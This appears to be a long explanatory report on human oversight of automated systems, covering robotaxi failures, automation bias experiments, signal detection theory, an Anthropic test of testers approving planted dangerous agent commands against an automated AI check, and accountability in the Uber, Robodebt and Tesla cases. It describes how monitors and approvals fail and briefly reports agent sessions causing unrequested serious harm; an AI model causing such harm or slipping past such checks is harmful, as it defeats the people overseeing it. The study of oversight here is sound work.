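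Three days after the hotline rule took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered for fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Waymo had an employee in the city's emergency centre, limits on where riders could hail its cars, and a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. Its cars still blocked junctions, and some drivers were stuck behind them for over three hours. Several Waymos ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to them. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie, who wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed".

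The useful decision would have been to keep more cars away before that point. Smith told ABC7 that such restrictions might work for a while but can't be permanent, because people such as hospital staff have to get to work. Limiting the number of cars would be less drastic than banning them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that the state can now restrict a company's fleet size, or where or in what weather it drives, when public safety requires it. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

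### What experienced users of software agents do

People who work with software agents also have to choose when to step in. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the main results:

| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the agent may act without any approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
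| Work steps that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action. Experienced users instead let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Growing trust is a plausible reason for the change in approvals, but not the only one. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

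More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. When Anthropic looked at why people interrupted an agent, 32% of the reasons involved giving it missing technical context or correcting it. Another 17% were that it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. The data don't show how many serious errors users caught, or how many they noticed too late.

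The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This saves the user from watching constantly, which matters because the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. But like a robotaxi, the agent won't ask for help with a problem it doesn't recognise.

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this slows them down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits when its customers are interrupted less. Its argument is still convincing for programming, where people can usually test an agent's changes and undo them before anyone else uses the code. The argument is much weaker for an agent that sends payments or deletes email, because the owner may not be able to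 undo these actions.

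## Why overseers miss errors and what helps them

Asking the owner to approve a payment helps only if she notices when the payment is wrong. People miss such errors because they trust a machine too readily, stop paying attention to it, or lose the skill needed to correct it.

### Trust, attention and skill

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias. The definition covers omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation.

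*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
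| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was fictitious, so these figures don't measure the error rate at any real clinic, but they show that expertise only partly protects against such errors.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. She added that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

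Rare errors are also harder to catch than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well under 1% of images in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. An overseer of a good AI system is in much the same position, because its errors are rare, and they become harder to catch as the system improves.

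Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is best known for arguing that automation erodes the skills operators need when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then takes over only when there is a problem. Handling a problem takes more skill than usual, but skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator may also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

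The first people to monitor an automated system usually learned the work by doing it themselves, but their successors didn't. The lender described earlier, whose software approves the ordinary loans and sends the difficult ones to an officer, may see no problem for years. Then it will hire officers who have never assessed an ordinary applicant and so have little to compare the difficult ones with.

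Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". Techno-optimists today make much the same point to argue for removing the overseer. Bainbridge instead concluded that automatic alarms should be used for continuous monitoring and that designers should plan properly for the work left to people.

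### Catching more errors, or just objecting more often

An overseer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or simply by objecting to more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and Gaube and colleagues made it part of their framework.

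The theory assumes that every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some of them look fine and some correct ones look odd. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the wrong and the correct outputs are in her eyes:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A reviewer's sensitivity is z of the percentage of errors she catches minus z of her false alarm rate. A false alarm is an objection to a correct output, and z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she catches 80% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 10%, the two z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so her sensitivity is about 2.1, compared with zero for someone who guessed.

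Now suppose errors become rare and the reviewer, tired of being wrong when she objects, raises her threshold until she catches only 50% of them. With the same sensitivity, her false alarm rate falls to about 1.7%. If ten outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the two thresholds give these results:

| | Ready to object | Reluctant to object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 990 correct outputs | 99 | 17 |
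| Total mistakes by the reviewer | 101 | 22 |

The reluctant reviewer makes far fewer mistakes than the other reviewer, so her reluctance isn't necessarily laziness. She does more harm only if missing an error is more than about 27 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Missing a wrong dose might well be that much worse, but she can't be expected to guess the ratio, so her employer should tell her what it is.

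The theory also matters for the earlier calculation of whether a reviewer helps, because moving the threshold changes the catch rate and the wrongful override rate together. A high catch rate therefore means little by itself. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, but they also raised false alarms, which suggests that people had mostly lowered their thresholds.

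An overseer's threshold for reporting an error can't explain every miss, because an overseer who isn't paying attention doesn't apply one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter sessions may help more than telling people how serious a miss is.

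### Clinicians reading knee scans

The same people can show automation bias and provide useful oversight. In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. They averaged 87.2% accuracy without the AI and 96.4% with it.

The researchers compared each clinician's two answers to the same scan, 8,000 pairs in all. The AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times and misled a clinician who had been right 132 times. Those 132 cases made up nearly half of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI. Yet in interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious.

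The published breakdown also allows a comparison with the AI alone, which was right about 91% of the time:

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians right without seeing its answer | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians right after seeing its answer | 99% | 67% |

A wrong answer from the AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about ten percentage points, but they still caught two-thirds of its errors and hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.9. They improved on the AI's performance, unlike the people in the average experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. They had medical training, the scan itself and the patient's history, so they could form an opinion without the AI. They were also checking scans for only one injury, in a laboratory, with nobody waiting.

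### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

An overseer may have to catch unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether people do this. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both traits.

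Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

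The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI replaced it with a preference for men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove their existing nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. However, the professionals didn't single out the discriminatory advice when they overrode the AI. In signal detection terms, they had low sensitivity, so urging them to object more would also have produced more objections to the fair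 AI.

A sum test is very different from a real job, and the professionals couldn't talk to the applicants. But follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest that real employers might do no better, because participants put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Overseers who do this will correct discrimination only if their employer wants them to.

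### Programmers approving an agent's commands

The starkest result comes from software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.)

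Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well regardless of session length.

For this task, a person who approves every action adds almost nothing to a good automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the check allowed. If the company had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 using the check alone.

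Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in this test. The check might just be stricter than the testers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic's customers reject about 3% of permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their sensitivity was only about 0.8. A check with the same sensitivity would have to block about two-thirds of harmless commands to block 89% of dangerous ones, so nobody would use it.

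Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It published the test to explain why the check was replacing manual approval as the default, and it says business teams using the check produce about 25% more code changes. The setting was artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. On the other hand, they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what.

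The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the sessions and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

### Fewer and larger decisions

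Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. A plan describes what the agent is about to do in terms the user cares about, and the agent presents it once rather than fifty times. The contrast suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more errors in them, because a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste.

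An automated check can also reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Suppose ten of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a check flags 89% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. A person who reviews only the flagged commands sees about 58 instead of 1,000, and roughly one in seven is dangerous instead of one in 100. She then has less reason to drift off or assume that everything is fine. Anthropic's product similarly returns to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

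The person can't catch what the check never flags, and in Anthropic's test 110 dangerous commands got past both the check and the person. Anthropic says its check doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is good advice, and it agrees with the case for approval before irreversible steps, but it leaves two of Bainbridge's problems unsolved. Somebody has to notice if the check stops working, and people who review only rare, high-stakes changes will get little practice.

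### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An overseer who writes down her own answer before seeing the machine's can't simply copy it. This could preserve some of the ten percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost on the knee scans when the AI was wrong. It would also keep overseers' skills in use.

Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment which reported that "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. But the clinician's first answer doesn't settle what she should do when the AI disagrees. If she always kept her first answer, she would lose most of the 833 corrections.

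This method also takes more time. With the AI's answer on screen, the clinicians averaged 9.4 seconds per scan instead of 14. A hospital that required a full reading first would lose that saving, so the method makes most sense where mistakes are serious or staff need the practice. It makes little sense for programmers' commands, since almost nobody would work out fifty commands by hand to compare them with the agent's.

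### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

Having the AI explain its predictions is a popular remedy, but the results have been disappointing. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could have been chance. The Commission's professionals also saw explanations: plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, including gender. They could see that the AI was marking women down, and they still followed it as readily as the fair AI. An explanation can make an error visible, but the overseer still has to recognize it as an error and want to correct it.

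A machine can still mislead people when it shows how confident it is, even though this information should help more by telling them where to look. The knee-scan AI displayed its confidence with a coloured bar, and the researchers told the clinicians beforehand not to rely on it when confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often when its stated confidence was just 25%.

The researchers then estimated the effect of hiding the AI's answer on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading cases would have fallen by 42% and useful corrections by only 3%, and the clinicians' total mistakes would have dropped from 290 to 265. They chose the 16 scans using the same data, so the true benefit is probably smaller. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation, hiding poor outputs helped when the person was better than the model, but showing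 everything worked best when the model was better.

Warnings have mixed effects. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible system errors checked the underlying information more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to pick more suitable applicants. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect, so organisations may not get careful review just by requiring someone to sign off.

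A general warning doesn't identify which output is wrong, so it may only lower an overseer's threshold for flagging errors. Information about the specific ways a system fails is more promising because it could improve her ability to distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that the benefits of both training and confidence scores appear inconsistent across studies.

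### Practice and feedback

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Where that is impractical, she wanted regular practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training should teach general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

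The lender could do this cheaply by having its officers decide a few ordinary applications each week without seeing the software's answers, then compare their decisions with those answers. The officers would also need to learn later which borrowers repaid their loans, because the software isn't always right. Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations seemed to help only alongside feedback supports this, as does the complaint from the Commission's participants that they never learned whether their decisions had been correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

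Practice becomes harder to justify as systems improve. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A techno-optimist can reply that a company would be paying more to catch fewer errors. That is a good reason to stop training people when a system's failures do little harm. An airline can't stop so easily, because a rare failure in the air may still need a pilot who can fly the plane manually.

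### Making oversight a job people can do well

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while real overseers do the work for months. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors through a three-month statistics course. Every week, besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

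The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they doubted that it made any difference. One tutor said they "don't know whether it helps". Halfway through, the researchers asked them what was wrong, and in week 9 they introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save a conversation for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
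- messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback so far

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and the page gave them what one called "a sense of community". They also valued seeing the assistant change, but it changed only once, and they still doubted whether their comments mattered.

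The study measured how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features. More motivated overseers may well catch more errors, but that is still a guess. The filter could do harm, because a tutor who picks the liveliest conversations may never see a dull one in which the assistant teaches a wrong formula. A sensible compromise would be to assign some conversations at random and let tutors choose the rest.

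The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer, a problem that lay outside the interface. One tutor realised they had treated something as a fault in one conversation but wanted it in another. Without a standard, nobody can say what counts as an error or calculate a catch rate. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody with authority over the assistant has to decide what it should do. For the statistics course, the lecturer could have started by deciding how much of a solution a hint may give away.

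## Who answers when an automated system causes harm

When an overseer misses an error and somebody gets hurt, the people affected may want an explanation, money for their losses, punishment for whoever was at fault, and a change that stops it happening again. One institution rarely provides all four. A criminal court can punish a driver without getting the car redesigned, and an insurer can pay a victim without finding out what went wrong. The aims can also conflict, because an engineer who fears prosecution has a good reason not to talk to investigators.

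### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an overseer without real control takes the blame and the damage to their reputation, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier written *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control. They found that people kept focusing on human responsibility even as automation replaced more of what humans did. They therefore expected no legal crisis when driverless cars arrived. They wanted more attention paid to designers and engineers, who know far more about the machine than its buyers do.

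Blame falls on the operator because her mistake comes seconds before the harm, may be on video, and belongs to one person. The design decision that left her as the last safeguard may have come out of a series of meetings a year earlier.

Philosophers have tried to spread responsibility more widely without blaming everybody. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) traces it to the people who decided to delegate a task to the machine. In one example, a care-home robot wrenches a man's shoulders while helping him stand, because he expressed his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower was running outside. Although nobody foresaw the injury, Porter would attribute it both to those who put the robot to work in the home and to those who designed and approved it. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether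 the robot's purpose justified the risk. On this view, the man could be owed an explanation and compensation even if nobody deserves punishment.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

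| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a crash is imminent, but its design rules out emergency braking that would only soften the impact |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |
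| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Vasquez had working brakes and steering. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and a rough calculation supports this. The car was a little over 100 metres from Herzberg when it detected her. At 45 mph, a driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average in the takeover studies described earlier, and then braked firmly would stop in about 84 metres. A person might not have spotted her as early as the sensors did, however. Phone records showed that Vasquez was streaming a television show. She had real control and didn't use it, so her case isn't a pure example of a moral crumple zone.

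But Uber had made her almost the only safeguard. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash, and its car avoided the collision in 17 of them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

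The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars its accident reports from civil suits for damages.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney's office (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. It found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (WAMC, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

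Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. Uber also made its test cars safer by putting a second operator back in them, monitoring the operators' attention in real time, and leaving Volvo's automatic braking available. The public got a thorough explanation of the crash. But the person convicted had the least say over how the job worked, which seems unfair even if she deserved the conviction.

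### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking, which left many people with debts even though no official had looked at their cases. The government wanted to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010, and it relied heavily on "income averaging" to identify who had been overpaid, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The benefits software described earlier, which spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over the months, closely resembles Robodebt.

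The government had compared welfare records with tax records for years before that, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year officials picked about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, and a compliance officer searched each one for relevant information, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). Under Robodebt, an averaged figure could become a debt by itself if the recipient didn't disprove it. Mortgage Business reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected more than A$750 million in wrongful debts from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

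Unlike the software, the compliance officers had chosen which mismatches were worth pursuing and could find out facts that weren't in the data, such as which months somebody had worked. A clerk who approved each averaged debt on a screen would have done neither. A techno-optimist could add that software with the right pay records might have needed no officer, and that's probably true for most cases. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that the averaging rule itself, as the government used it, was inaccurate and didn't comply with the law on calculating income.

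People could appeal their debts, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision corrected one person's debt and left the calculation unchanged for everyone else. Appeals can correct a system only if someone counts the reversals, looks for a common cause and has the power to suspend the software.

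A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The public did not get a full explanation until a royal commission reported in July 2023. Labor had promised the commission before winning the 2022 election, so the explanation may well have depended on a change of government. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

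### The verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company, which the Arizona prosecutors could not do. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did so in August 2025.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay in charge. He pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and taking the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

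*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the evidence. The driver, McGee, accepted that watching the road was his job. His Tesla had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road.

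The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

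In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also made the techno-optimist argument that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many careful ones, and that a company that has to pay for the reckless drivers' crashes may drop the feature, which would "cost lives". Several business and insurance groups agree. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind.

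These arguments are good on automatic braking but much weaker on the strikeouts. A penalty that a driver can cancel by shifting into park and back has little effect, and Tesla could have made it last longer with existing technology. It's less clear that a longer penalty would have saved Benavides Leon, because one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

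The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw the verdict out, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its brief on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

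### Ways to make someone answer

An organisation or a lawmaker can choose among several arrangements, most of which serve only one or two of the four aims well:

| Arrangement | Mainly useful for | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named person who can stop the system | Correcting it quickly | The person has the title but not the power |
| Records of what the overseer saw and did | Explaining | Only the company can read them |
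| Compulsory incident reports | Finding patterns to correct | Nobody acts on them |
| Independent investigation | Explaining | It comes late, and its advice binds nobody |
| Appeal to a person who can reverse the outcome | Correcting one decision | The same error keeps happening to others |
| Insurance | Compensating | The insurer pays and nobody learns why |
| Liability placed on the maker | Compensating and deterring | Victims don't notice the harm or can't prove it |

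Naming a person as responsible for an automated system is useful only if she can stop the system without first persuading the people who profit from it. Otherwise the company has chosen in advance who will be its "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

In the earlier example of the lender's loan officer, a log that reads "approved by officer 12" is enough to blame her, but it doesn't show whether she had a chance of noticing the error. A useful record would include the information on her screen, how long she had it open, how many other cases she handled that day and what she had the authority to change. It should also cover decisions made above her, because detailed records of the overseer alone tend to push the blame towards her. Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez for the whole trip, but the footage couldn't show why the company thought one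 operator was enough.

Victims also need access to crash data. According to Electrek (2025), McGee's car sent video and other crash data to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy, so only Tesla had it. Electrek accuses the company of deliberately withholding the data for years. Tesla replies that the judge rejected the claim of bad faith and found that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered. Whoever is right, an injured person's claim shouldn't depend on data that only the defendant has. Storing a copy with an independent body would prevent most such disputes.

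Incident reports might have helped in Arizona, where state officials had collected no safety information from the companies. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, and other drivers had often run into the back of the test car. But once, the safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. An official who had read about that near miss might have asked why Uber was about to rely on a single operator.

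### New rules in Britain and the EU

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before anyone is hurt by requiring each authorised self-driving car to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for its driving, but they must take over when the car issues a valid request. A company that hides or falsifies safety information can commit a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

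This comes closer than most laws to covering all four aims, but it isn't fully in force. In 2025 the government announced that it planned full implementation for the second half of 2027. The law also protects drivers only while an authorised car is driving itself. It would not cover someone like Vasquez, a safety driver in an unauthorised test car, or McGee, who was using a driver-assistance system. Moral crumple zones are most likely in situations like these, where a person and a machine share the driving.

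The EU has concentrated on compensation. Its revised product liability directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries and certain other damage from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and it explicitly covers software. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the directive also requires disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help someone in Angulo's position, who needs the manufacturer's data to prove his case.

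Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a rejected loan applicant or someone with a false welfare debt. A proposed directive on AI liability would have made some of those claims easier to bring, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

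### Liability and insurance instead of an overseer

Techno-optimists can take the idea behind these laws further and argue that strict liability removes the need for a regulator to decide whether a person belongs in the loop. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Suppose a robotaxi company must pay for every crash its cars cause, and a team of remote overseers would cost $3 million a year. If the team would prevent ten crashes a year that each do $500,000 of harm, the company avoids paying $5 million and should hire the team. If the team would prevent only two, the company avoids paying only $1 million and would do better to spend the $3 million on sensors.

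Making the company pay for harm regardless of fault has advantages over requiring an overseer. Victims don't have to prove who was careless, so they should get paid sooner. The fleet's insurer can raise its price after a bad year or refuse to renew until the company fixes a defect. There is also less reason to look for an operator to blame, because the company pays either way. For robotaxis, whose crashes are visible and whose owners are known, liability and insurance could do much of what people want from a live overseer.

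The plan works less well when many people each suffer a small loss. If a lender's software wrongly refuses 10,000 people at a cost of $500 each, the total harm is $5 million. But if only one victim in a hundred claims compensation, the lender pays $50,000 and has no financial reason to spend $3 million on a remedy. A class action can combine small claims, as one did for Robodebt, but that scheme had already run for more than four years. The incentive is also weaker for a government, because taxpayers pay.

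Harm that is hard to prove, such as the missed diagnoses discussed earlier, causes the same problem even when it is large. Irreversible harm poses a different problem, because the company may be unable to pay for it. A start-up with $20 million can lose no more in a $500 million disaster than in a $20 million one. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers are willing to sell it. But compensation can't bring back the dead, so people may reasonably want safeguards against fatal errors as well.

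Larger awards could correct some of this. If only one victim in five proves a claim, the award has to be five times the loss for the company to face the full cost of the harm it does. Economists use this argument to justify punitive damages. It is awkward for techno-optimists who want liability to replace overseers, because they need large awards in exactly the cases where harm is hard to prove. Tesla and the business groups that support it say such awards deter innovation, and they object to treating manufacturers as insurers, which is roughly what strict liability does. Their complaint that awards are unpredictable is fair, but publishing the multiples in advance would address it better than limiting every award to the same low multiple.

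### Penalties and the human fallback

Bauer uses similar arithmetic to model how penalties affect whether a company keeps people who can really take over from its AI. In the model, a supplier contracted for expert work uses AI and promises that skilled staff will step in if it fails. The client can check that these people exist but not that they are still competent, and their skills are likely to fade while the AI performs well.

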